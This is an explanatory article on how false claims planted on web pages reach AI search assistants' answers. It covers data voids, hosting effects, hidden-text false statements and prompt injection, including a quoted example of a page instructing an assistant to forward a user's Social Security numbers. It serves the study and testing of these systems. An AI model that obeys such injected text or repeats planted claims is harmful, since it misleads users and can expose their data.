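# Search pipeline or model: what makes AI assistants resist false claims planted on the web

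## How a planted claim gets from a web page into an answer

AI search assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing a reply, usually with links. Some people publish pages so that these assistants will find them and repeat a false or self-serving claim. Such pages are planted content. An assistant may avoid repeating the claim because of its pipeline or because of the model's disposition. The pipeline is everything around the language model: the index of pages, the ranking, the source filters, the instructions and the citation rules. The disposition is the model's trained tendency to accept, doubt or reject what it reads.

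In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a small test that shows how hard it is to separate the role of the search pipeline from that of the model. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. The site gets little traffic, but within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini reproduced the text almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results page. Claude did not repeat the claim.

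Gizmodo attributed this to Claude being "either more discerning" or slower to catch on, but the test can't distinguish the two. Perhaps Claude's search never returned Germain's page, or ranked it too low for it to reach the model. Or perhaps the model read the page and rejected the claim. Either way, the claim would be missing from the answer. If the page never reached the model, the same model might well repeat the claim once the page ranked high enough, whereas a higher ranking would not change the answer of a model that had already rejected the claim.

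Later events do not settle the matter. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio discussion of May 2026, Germain recalled that the chatbots at first sometimes answered that the ranking might be a joke. After he revised the article, the doubts stopped and the false answer persisted for weeks. By the time of the broadcast, Google's AI was calling the ranking a hoax, but this may not have been skepticism, because the BBC had published Germain's account of the trick, which the search could return, and Germain had told Google about it himself. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same trick with a page naming herself champion, but the assistant she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. It was still repeating a false claim, so skepticism does not explain why her page failed. Germain guesses that more pages carried his name, including the BBC article that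 said the claim was false.

### The path of a planted page

Neither the pipeline nor the model controls what gets published, but the publisher's choice of topic matters a great deal. Nobody had written about hot-dog-eating journalists before Germain, which made the subject a data void, a topic on which little or no reliable material exists online. In a data void, the assistant finds nothing to contradict the planted page. As Futurism noted, the models' training data did not contain an answer either, so the assistants had to search. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids from harmless made-up subjects, published a single page on each, and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page or its content appeared in 31% of 504 answers.

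Before any of that can happen, a search engine has to index the page, which means crawling and storing it so that a query can match it. This step depends entirely on the search pipeline, and it takes time. Google indexed the better-placed pages in that study within 48 hours, but the researchers saw AI-related crawlers reach them only ten days after launch. They took their measurements on day 25, once the answers had become fairly stable from one run to the next. Someone who checks after a single day can mistake slow indexing for a careful model. Fifteen of the study's pages sat where search engines had little reason to find them, and they surfaced in none of 135 answers, but that isn't evidence that the models were skeptical. The same three assistants surfaced the remaining pages 42.3% of the time.

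When somebody asks a question, the model usually decides whether to search and in what words, although the harness (the part of the pipeline that runs the model: its instructions, tools and search loop) determines how much freedom it has. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three harnesses. In the simplest, software passes the user's exact words to a search engine and gives the model whatever comes back. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's web answers between March and July 2026. In contrast to that simple harness, GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words in 1,600 answers. It averaged 1.45 searches per answer, and when the question was in Chinese, it searched only in English in 69.6% of runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking ran nearly twelve searches per answer, and after the first round more than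 half of its queries named a particular website to search within.

The model therefore partly determines retrieval, the step in which a search system selects pages for a query. A planted page can drop out before any ranking or filter is applied because the model searched in another language or only on sites it had named itself. What the model learned in training also affects its searches. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected answers to 651 questions about US home internet every day from June to September 2026, and found that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 nano in this study, included brands it already knew in its searches.

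The search pipeline ranks pages by scoring them against the query. A component called a reranker may then reorder the retrieved pages before the model sees them. Google's public results are a poor guide to which pages an assistant will cite. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, up to five pages of Google results contained on average only 6.4% of the addresses that GPT-5.5 Instant cited for a question. Results also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated each question 20 times, 44.5% of the addresses that came up appeared in only one run. If someone asks an assistant once and does not see a planted claim, the search may have missed the page in that run.

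Researchers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retrieval system supplies a language model with documents before the model answers a question. A typical RAG system, as Dong and colleagues point out, searches a fixed collection that its developer owns and can audit. A search assistant draws on the open web, through rankings its developer may not control, so results about planted documents in a company's own collection only partly apply to web search.

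The pipeline also includes source filters, which remove or demote pages because of who published them. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google updated its published spam policies in May 2026 to explicitly include attempts to manipulate AI answers, a change Google describes as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The written policy doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch these attempts. Germain told On Point that he found somebody else using the same trick on the day of the update.

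Whatever survives the earlier steps can enter the context, which is the text available to the model when it writes the answer. Both the pipeline and the model affect what enters. The search tool returns each page's address, title and a short extract, and sometimes the full text. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored real search results for the experiments in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* and found that about 30% came with little more than the extract, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. In many assistants the model then chooses which pages to open, so a page can appear in the search log even if the model never read it.

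The model's skepticism matters only once the planted page is in its context. Its answer may then state the claim as fact, attribute it to the website, weigh it against other sources or leave it out. Adoption means that the answer states the planted claim as true or recommends the planted target. The model determines which of these happens, though the harness's instructions can push it either way. The answer may also cite the page or include a warning. The pipeline's citation rules govern the links, while the warnings come mostly from the model. Of the 149 answers in which Guerra and colleagues found their planted content cited or used, only 26.8% included any hedge or warning.

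### The chain formula

A planted claim has to get through every one of these steps, so the probabilities multiply. Grouping the steps into three gives

P(adoption) = P(retrieved) × P(kept in context, given retrieved) × P(adopted, given in context)

Here P(retrieved) covers indexing, the query and the ranking. P(kept in context, given retrieved) covers reranking, filtering and the choice of pages to open. P(adopted, given in context) covers how the model responds to what it has read. Some studies report their results in roughly this form. *RAG Safety* (2025) studies systems that answer questions from a database of linked facts. It gives the share of questions for which retrieval returned the planted facts and, among those questions, the share that the model answered as the attacker wanted. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) studies assistants that write software. It combines retrieval and filtering into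 one step by counting a planted document as retrieved only if it reaches the final context.

Suppose testers plant one page with a false claim for each of 200 questions and test two assistants, A and B. A's search retrieves the planted page for 160 questions, the page reaches the model's context in 120 of them, and the model adopts the claim in 30. B's search retrieves the page for 80 questions, the page reaches the model's context in 40, and the model adopts the claim in 30.

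A: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.15

B: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.15

Both assistants repeat the planted claim 15% of the time, so they would look the same in a test like Germain's. But A's model rejects three out of four planted claims that it reads, while B's model accepts three out of four. B's rate is as low as A's because its pipeline seldom shows the model a planted claim. If B's maker moved to a search service that let through as many planted claims as A's does, B's rate would rise to 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45%. Claude's rate in February 2026 was about zero, which a zero for any one of the three factors would have produced.

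The formula assumes that the claim can reach the answer only through the planted page. That assumption is safe for an invented contest but much less safe for a real company. In ChatGPT's answers, 46% of the brand mentions that Chen and Koudas counted had no supporting page, so a tester has to ask the same questions without the planted page to learn how often the model would have named the target anyway. The three factors must also come from the same questions. Multiplying P(retrieved) from a study of the live web by an adoption rate from a laboratory test that always gives the model the planted page could produce a result that is well off. The search is most likely to find a planted page where little else exists on the topic, which is also where the model has the least to check it against.

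The factors also do not separate neatly into pipeline and model effects, so the three numbers alone are not enough to divide the credit between the two. The 45% for B assumes that B's model would write similar queries and open similar pages with the new search service, which it may not.

### Planted evidence and prompt injection

Germain's page stated false facts but gave the assistants no instructions. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a page contains text telling the model what to do. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a setting where placement in the search results was guaranteed. They put either an instruction to the model or a made-up factual statement in parts of a web page that software reads but human visitors don't see. Across 13 models and 44 questions, the instruction got the planted product or service recommended in 0.3% of cases and the false statement in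 2.4%. That is 2 cases against 14, and 8 of the 14 came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the gap deserves only modest weight. Fabricated evidence in plain view succeeded far more often, in 14% to 37% of cases across three different forms. A model can be nearly immune to instructions in web pages and still accept false evidence, so a good score against prompt injection is little evidence that a model resists planted claims.

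### What studies count as success

Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted content has the intended effect. The studies differ in what that effect is and in which steps between the web page and the answer the content has to get through.

| Work | What counts as success | Must the page get past a search system? |
|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | The answer cites the page, uses its content or lists its link | Yes, on the live web |
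| Chen and colleagues | The answer recommends the planted product or service | No, the testers put it among the results |
| Dong and colleagues | The answer shows the particular harm that the test case aims at | No, the testers add it to the first search |
| *CodePoisonRAG* | The planted document reaches the context and the generated code has the intended flaw | Yes, in the assistant's document collection |

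Guerra and colleagues' 31% consists of the 28.6% of answers that cited the page, the 1.0% that used its content without a link, and the 1.4% that listed the link but used none of the content. Answers in the last group did not adopt the claim. Strictly, neither did answers that repeated a claim with a warning that no other source confirmed it. Excluding both groups leaves 109 of 504 answers, or about 22%.

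Citation is an uncertain measure of a page's influence on an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures how often an assistant selects a page separately from how much the page shapes the answer's text, and *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) treats exposure, citation and influence as three separate outcomes. Studies also define "cited" differently. Jiang and colleagues count a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it as support for a reference it selected, whether or not the user sees the page's link.

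The highest figure in these studies is the 90.5% that Dong and colleagues measured in September 2025 for GPT-4.1 mini, in a harness that gave the model no control over the search. It measures something different from the 31%, so the gap between them does not show that assistants have since become far more resistant. The 90.5% covers five kinds of risk, including prompt injection and advertising, and the testers used only cases that had already misled a trial assistant. They also gave the page to the model directly, whereas Guerra and colleagues had to wait for a search engine to find theirs.

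## What the companies disclose about their search systems

To use the chain formula, a tester has to know which parts of an assistant could stop a planted page. For commercial assistants, most of that knowledge has to come from the companies' own documents. Google writes for website owners who want to appear in its results, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft write for developers who want to add web search to their own software. OpenAI also publishes a long description of how it wants its models to behave. The companies didn't write these documents to explain resistance to false claims, so the useful facts are scattered among advice on page speed, prices and error codes.

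### Google's index, ranking and spam rules

Google states in its current guide for website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, use Google's own index and the core ranking systems behind ordinary search results. The ranking systems retrieve pages, Google's software reviews the relevant information on them, and the answer links to pages that support it. The model also affects retrieval, because it writes several related queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A planted page praising one brand of herbicide could then reach the answer even though the user never asked about herbicides.

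A page qualifies for these features only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a short extract. An earlier Google page, *AI features and your website*, listed no other technical requirement. The current guide also requires the site to be included in the generative AI features through its settings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Testers who publish their own harmless pages need to check that setting, because a site excluded from the features would produce an adoption rate of zero with any model.

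Google also notes on the earlier page that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Google shows an Overview only when its systems determine that it would add to the ordinary results, so a study has to count missing Overviews separately from rejected claims. Both documents are about Google Search, and they don't establish which systems the separate Gemini app uses, though it also repeated Germain's hot dog ranking.

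Google enforces its spam policy with automated systems and some human review, and it may lower an offending site in the results or remove it. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the clarification about AI answers to May 15, 2026, the same day Google (2026) announced its guide for website owners. The clarification added no new rule, so any later drop in planted claims in Google's answers could only have come from something else, such as stricter enforcement of the existing rules.

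The policy mostly describes techniques, such as hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages. Germain's article was a single visible page on his own site, and none of those rules clearly applies to it. Google's general definition of spam covers techniques that deceive users, but to apply it here Google would have to establish first that the contest never happened. The rule on hidden text matters more for interpreting laboratory studies. On the live web, Google's spam systems might remove the kind of page in which Chen and colleagues hid false statements, but their test did not include that filtering.

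Google enforces its policy on third-party content that takes advantage of a host site's reputation differently inside and outside the European Economic Area. Google can therefore filter results for the same query differently in Paris and Chicago, so a tester should record where each query came from.

Google also gives some sources more prominence. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes a "Preferred" label for publishers the user has chosen and a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting that other outlets often refer to. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced further changes to how Google displays links in its AI answers. These labels help readers judge a source, but they are not evidence that the model gave the source more weight when it wrote the answer.

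Some of Google's statements describe aims that it may later drop. 9to5Google reported an earlier list of safeguards, in which Google said it would limit user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice and aimed to avoid showing AI Overviews for hard news. In July 2026, journalists asked Google 30 questions about recent false news stories for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, and an Overview appeared for 27 of them. Google may have dropped the restriction, or it may never have covered questions like these. Either way, the earlier statement can't be used to explain a 2026 result.

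In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google describes Overviews as built to surface information "backed up by top web results". In a version on the US Justice Department's website, Google wrote that they "only" surface such information. If the stronger wording were accurate, the model would add nothing from memory, and every false statement in an Overview would come from a web page. That is hard to accept, because NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Even if Overviews did rely only on top web results, that would not keep out false claims in a data void, where the top result may be the planted page.

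### Search tools for developers

OpenAI's *Web search* documents the tool that lets developers connect models such as GPT-6.2 Astra to the web. It explains how to turn search on, restrict it and read its output, but not who runs the index or how the tool ranks pages. Anthropic's *Web search tool* omits the same information. Both companies describe the controls in detail, and these are more useful to a tester than a general account of ranking would be.

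The most obvious control is the domain list. A developer using OpenAI's tool can name up to 100 websites to search or up to 100 to avoid. Anthropic also lets developers allow or block sites, but its tool rejects a request that contains both kinds of list. Microsoft's *Web search*, for developers who run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, offers domain filtering too. One of OpenAI's examples restricts a medical question to five sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. With that list, hardly any planted page could reach the model, however readily the model accepts false claims. But developers choose these lists themselves, so a tester can't infer from them which sites ChatGPT or the Claude app leaves out by default.

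A documented filter may also fail to block some sites. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user reported that blocked sites still came through in 13 of 213 cases. One reply suggested that the tool might apply the filter after retrieving pages instead of before. This is one developer's complaint about one setup, but it is a reason to check that a filter works before crediting it for an assistant's resistance to false claims.

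OpenAI's tool also logs each search, usually with the query, and for reasoning models it logs each page the model opens. Developers can request a full list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations. That list can show that the search returned a planted page even when the answer never mentions it. OpenAI describes the list first as every address "retrieved" and then as every address the model "consulted". These are separate events in the chain formula, so a tester can't determine both factors from this list alone.

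Other settings change what the model sees. Developers can choose a low, medium or high amount of text from the search results, and they can limit the tool to cached or indexed pages instead of the live web. Either choice could change how often a planted claim appears in the answer, even with the same model. A test report that names the model but omits these settings describes only part of the system that was tested.

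Whether an assistant searches at all can also depend on the setup. In OpenAI's newer developer interface, the model decides whether to search, while in the older one it always searches. Claude also decides, and Anthropic says it searches for recent events, prices and facts about particular organizations, but answers from memory on established facts and basic science. A developer's instructions can change when it searches. If someone plants a false claim about settled science, Claude may never retrieve it because it may answer without searching. In that case, neither source filters nor Claude's judgment of web content would explain why the claim is missing from the answer.

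In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run a short program that filters search results before they enter its context. Anthropic calls this dynamic filtering. It belongs partly to the pipeline, which makes the filtering possible, and partly to the model, which writes the filter, so replacing the model would also replace the filter. Anthropic presents dynamic filtering as a way to keep out irrelevant text and use fewer tokens (the units in which it bills text), not as a defense against false claims. A planted page that exactly answers the user's question is likely to look relevant.

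Developers can turn off dynamic filtering, so that every search result goes into Claude's context and P(kept in context, given retrieved) equals 1. Suppose the search returns a planted page in 100 runs without the filter and 100 runs with it, and Claude adopts the claim in 40 of the first hundred and 20 of the second. If Claude accepts the claim equally often whenever it sees it, the filter let through half of the planted pages, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. That assumption could easily fail, because the filter may also remove pages that contradict the claim. Testers can't simply read what Claude read, because Anthropic encrypts the text of the results and leaves visible the address, the title, the date of the last update and, for cited passages, up to 150 characters.

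Both companies are clearer about citations. OpenAI's tool includes them in the answer by default, and developers who display web results must make the citations prominent and clickable. Anthropic's standard interface always includes citations, but the company says the version for Managed Agents, its service for running agents, does not. If a study measured how often Claude cites a planted page, its results would therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

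### What the companies tell the model about weak sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version says the assistant should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. This rule does not explain how the model should recognize a reliable source, or what it should do in a data void, where the only source may be the website of the person making the claim.

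OpenAI lets users and developers change this default, except where people expect objectivity. The exception applies particularly to ChatGPT, where other companies' customizations must not introduce biases that would leave users badly informed. A developer's product and ChatGPT could therefore run the same model and treat the same page differently while both following OpenAI's rules.

The Model Spec goes into far more detail on web pages that contain instructions. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should summarize the article and ask whether the user wants this done. In another, an attacker has altered a company's internal page to include an instruction to disable a login protection, and the assistant should ask for confirmation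 before doing anything. Both are examples of prompt injection, which Germain's page did not use.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Half of the questions in the NPR test assumed that a false story was true and asked why it had happened. But NPR collected the answers in mid-July, so the published clarification can't explain them unless OpenAI had already trained its models to behave that way.

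The release notes also show that a model's name may not identify exactly what was tested. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at some settings. It reduced the Extended setting too, by mistake, and restored it on February 4. On January 22 it changed the instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, and on February 10 it updated that model's style and quality. Two people who tested "GPT-5.2" a month apart could have tested noticeably different systems. In March OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so someone who sends hundreds of questions from one account may finish the test on a smaller model.

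In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant gave better answers when searching the web and used fewer unnecessary caveats. Training a model to drop such caveats may lower its score in a study that counts an answer as resistant only when it contains a warning, even if the model accepts no more false claims than before.

The following table compares what these documents disclose. Its entries on the search systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based on developer documentation, and the companies may disclose more elsewhere, such as on their pages about crawlers. "Not checked" means that no judgment was made. The table leaves out Perplexity, xAI and Meta, but this does not mean that they disclose nothing.

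| | Google (AI Overviews, AI Mode) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the index | Disclosed: Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not checked |
| Ranking and spam | Partly disclosed: the core ranking and spam systems apply, without the weights | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not checked |
| Excluded or preferred sources | Partly disclosed: spam sites can drop or disappear, and users can choose preferred publishers | Partly disclosed: domain lists for developers | Partly disclosed: domain lists for developers | Partly disclosed: domain filtering for developers |
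| What the model should do with weak sources | Partly disclosed: Overviews should rest on top web results | Partly disclosed: prefer reliable sources | Partly disclosed: note disputed claims and conflicting sources | Not checked |
| Citation rules | Disclosed: links to supporting pages that qualify for ordinary search | Disclosed: on by default, clickable, with a full source list on request | Disclosed: always on in the standard interface | Not checked |

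### What the companies have tested

None of the tests that the companies describe in these documents measures how often a model rejects a false claim it has found on the web. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) comes closest. It measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 requirements, or fewer than three per requirement on average. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. The pass rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

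The 89% doesn't measure resistance to planted content. The conversations are simple, everyday ones, and Guo and Wolfe still want to add tool use and adversarial settings, among other things. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since these don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and may have favored its own way of answering, although the researchers checked the grading against human labels on sample responses.

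*SpecEval* (2025) describes a method for auditing models for gaps between their behavior and their makers' published specifications. Software extracts the rules from a specification, writes prompts to test them and has models judge the responses. *SpecEval* proposes that, at minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules when the company's own model is the judge. An independent judge might still disagree. Guo and Wolfe call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and treat it as a goal that the company's models have only partly reached.

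According to 9to5Google, Google said its own tests had found AI Overviews about as accurate as Featured Snippets, the quoted extracts it shows above some search results, but it released no data. General accuracy would also be a poor measure of resistance to planted claims. Most searches don't return a planted page, so an assistant could score well on ordinary questions and still accept nearly every planted claim it reads.

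Companies also publish system cards, which report on tests of a new model. Chen and colleagues' results showed that a prompt injection score in a system card can't replace a test with false evidence. A system card would be relevant to planted content if it reported how often the model adopted a false statement that gave no instructions, and in what share of cases the statement was in the model's context.

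### How companies explained good results to NPR

In August 2026 NPR published a test of six chatbots and several search engines that it ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots rejected most of the false stories. In the company comments NPR printed, Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that the company designs Claude to surface reliable information and to note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint. Noting disputes and viewpoints is the model's behavior, but surfacing reliable information could refer to the search results, Claude's choice of pages or what Claude writes. Aciman did not say how much each contributed.

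OpenAI quoted its rule about reliable sources, which has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT could follow the rule because its search returned only reliable pages, or because the model picked the reliable pages out of a mixed set. Both would produce the same answers until someone planted a page that ranked well. Meta's spokesperson, Dana Still, told NPR that the company's protections are "built in at every stage". But both of Still's examples, filtering the training data and safety-focused training, concern the model and not the search system, even though Meta AI had access to the web in the test.

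Microsoft told NPR that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages people to check the sources. Google objected to NPR's method, saying that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. xAI, which NPR calls SpaceXAI, did not respond.

Some companies' actions after the test may be more informative than their comments. Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with it. This removed the false answers by changing the pipeline, but the model behind the summaries may be just as likely to repeat false claims as before. Google said that it had updated some of its responses. Repeating NPR's questions now would partly measure these repairs, so a fair retest needs new questions about stories the companies have not seen.

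### From a list of parts to their effects

Company documents are good evidence that a product has a particular component on a particular date, for example that Google's spam systems apply to AI Overviews or that Claude can filter its own search results. They cannot show how much the component contributes, which depends on how often it stops a planted page that would otherwise have got through.

The makers of assistants A and B from the worked example could truthfully publish the same description: a web index, a spam filter, an instruction to prefer reliable sources and a link for every claim. They could fill in every cell of the table with "disclosed" without revealing that B's model is three times as likely as A's to accept a planted claim that it reads. A component that a company doesn't disclose isn't necessarily weak or missing, since the company may have good reason to keep the details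 of a spam filter from the people the filter is meant to stop.

To measure a component's effect, a tester has to switch it off, vary it or count what passes through it. Developers can do this with domain lists, the amount of text from search results and Claude's dynamic filtering. They can't do it with Google's ranking and spam systems, or with whatever index and ranking OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools use. To test those, outsiders have to publish harmless pages and see whether the assistants find them.

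## Testing whether planted pages are found at all

Publishing a harmless page and looking for it in an assistant's answers tests the real product on the live web, including everything the company does to select sources, disclosed or not. But the tester usually sees only the finished answer, and the search may have returned pages that the answer never mentions. P(retrieved), the first factor in the chain formula, is therefore at least the share of answers in which the page appears.

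### How to set up a live test

Guerra and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, as did Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Both groups first invented topics that nobody had written about, so that they could trace an assistant's claims to their own pages.

An invented topic has to be harmless, because assistants may repeat it to strangers. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server (Tangermann, *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*). Chatbots were diagnosing people with it within weeks, and peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake studies, according to Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*. Guerra and colleagues discarded an invented medical regimen that could have hurt someone, and Liu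 and colleagues avoided health, finance, elections and public safety.

The tester then asks the assistants about the topic before publishing anything. Liu and colleagues required the share of assistants that made at least one specific factual claim about it to be below 0.05. They used ten assistants, so a single substantive answer disqualified a topic. Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a random 23 of their 56 topics. It rejected 17 and linked the other six to existing concepts. Three of those six answers contained unsourced claims, which a tester could later have mistaken for effects of the planted page.

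Each page also carries markers, made-up names, phrases or figures that exist nowhere else. If an answer repeats one, the content came from the page even if the answer doesn't link to it. One page by Guerra and colleagues explained why small aircraft are always red and credited the finding to a fictional Professor Benji Nato. Markers also let researchers run tests on subjects that people already discuss. Liu and colleagues published articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and checked beforehand only that their invented statistics and sources did not already appear.

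The questions should not borrow the page's distinctive wording. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from each page to otherwise neutral questions, the share of answers in which the page appeared rose from 31.0% to 38.7% across the three products. Both versions are realistic, because a user who has just read a planted claim on social media might well ask about it in those words, but a tester has to report which version they used.

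After publishing the pages, the tester waits for search engines to index them and then asks the assistants the test questions repeatedly. Guerra and colleagues considered the answers stable enough to measure once more than 80% of topics had the same outcome as on the previous run for each of the three products. Between 14% and 18% of topics had still changed since that run. For every answer, the tester records the date, product, model, location and exact question, and whether and how the planted page appeared.

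Finally, the tester takes the pages down and keeps querying the assistants for a while. Liu and colleagues deleted their first set of articles after the measurements on day 11, and some assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao, were still citing them on day 15. A claim can therefore persist after its page is deleted, perhaps because the assistant relies on a stored copy.

### One page for each of 56 topics

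Guerra and colleagues collected their 504 answers by asking each of the three products about each topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, but the rate depended heavily on where the researchers had hosted it.

The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, which they call high visibility, 21 on new sites they submitted to Google for indexing (medium visibility), and 15 on new sites they left for search engines to discover (low visibility). The table gives the share of answers in which the page appeared.

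| Product | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 38.3% | 42.9% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% | 29.8% |
| All three | 56.1% | 29.1% | 0% | 31.0% |

The search pipeline probably caused Gemini's fall from 78.3% to 14.3%. Google had indexed both groups of pages within 48 hours, so slow indexing doesn't explain it. Gemini cited or used the high-visibility page in 78.3% of answers. By the chain formula, that page must have reached the model's context at least 78.3% of the time, and the model must have drawn on it in at least 78.3% of those cases. If the model treated medium-visibility pages the same way, they reached its context in at most 0.143 ÷ 0.783, or about 18%, of cases.

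That calculation could be wrong if the model itself trusted the new sites less. The two groups of pages also covered different topics, but the topics alone are unlikely to explain the result, because ChatGPT did slightly worse with the high-visibility group. The search system ChatGPT used apparently gave the older website no advantage.

The researchers report the effect of hosting as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A page that appears in 75% of answers has odds of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and a page that appears in 50% has odds of 1, so the odds ratio between them is 3. The ratio of the two percentages is only 1.5, so a large odds ratio can make a difference seem bigger than the percentages do.

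The odds ratio for high visibility is 17.5, the largest in the study. It compares high-visibility pages with the average of all three visibility levels (taken on a logarithmic scale), not with low-visibility pages. The odds ratio for medium visibility is 3.43, so the odds for a high-visibility page were about 5.1 times those for a medium-visibility page (17.5 ÷ 3.43).

The 5.1 is safer to quote than the 17.5. No low-visibility page appeared, and an ordinary regression can't assign a finite effect to a group with no successes. The researchers' method produces a finite estimate by assuming from the start that extreme effects are unlikely. That estimate lowers the average against which they measure the other two visibility levels, so the 17.5 depends partly on the assumption. The study also can't show which feature of the older website helped, because it didn't test the site's age, links from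 other sites and automatic indexing separately.

The analysis also has to allow for the fact that 504 answers came from only 56 topics. On the same established website, a page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about it. A page on the supposed return of infrared transfer between phones appeared in none. Counting these as 18 independent observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The regression therefore gives each topic its own starting level, known as a random intercept:

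log-odds(page appears) = baseline + hosting + kind of topic + subject area + writing features + product + tone + topic's own intercept

The topic intercepts vary around zero with an estimated variance of 1.899 (a standard deviation of about 1.38). A topic one standard deviation above the average therefore has roughly four times the odds (e^1.38) of an average topic under the same conditions. Differences between topics account for about 37% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, so the results of a test that plants pages on only three or four topics may depend more on the topics chosen than on the assistant.

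The topic also mattered. Claims attached to a recent event, such as an air show, appeared most often (odds ratio 3.57 against the average), while questions that presupposed a conspiracy brought up the planted page least often (0.29). The researchers suggest that search engines favor recent pages and that loaded questions make the assistants more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

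Tone made little difference. The page appeared in 33.9% of answers to excited questions and 28.0% of answers to skeptical ones, a gap that could be chance. The three products also had similar overall rates, even though hosting affected them very differently. The results rule out any tone or product doubling or halving the odds relative to the average, but they don't rule out smaller effects.

### Which websites the assistants cite

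A planted page can be on its author's own website or on a large site that accepts posts from the public. Assistants often cite sites of the second kind. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants 120 questions, in Chinese and English, about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. They collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

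Each assistant's 20 most cited domains accounted for a large share of its citations, from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. These domains differed between assistants. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two top-20 lists by dividing the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.201, which corresponds to six or seven shared domains out of 20. A planted post that is well placed to reach one assistant may therefore rarely reach another, regardless of how their models would handle it.

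Some assistants also cited their owners' websites heavily. Baidu's domains received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share of the other assistants' citations. ByteDance's domains received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5 times their share elsewhere. The index or the ranking is a more likely cause of this pattern than a model's general skepticism.

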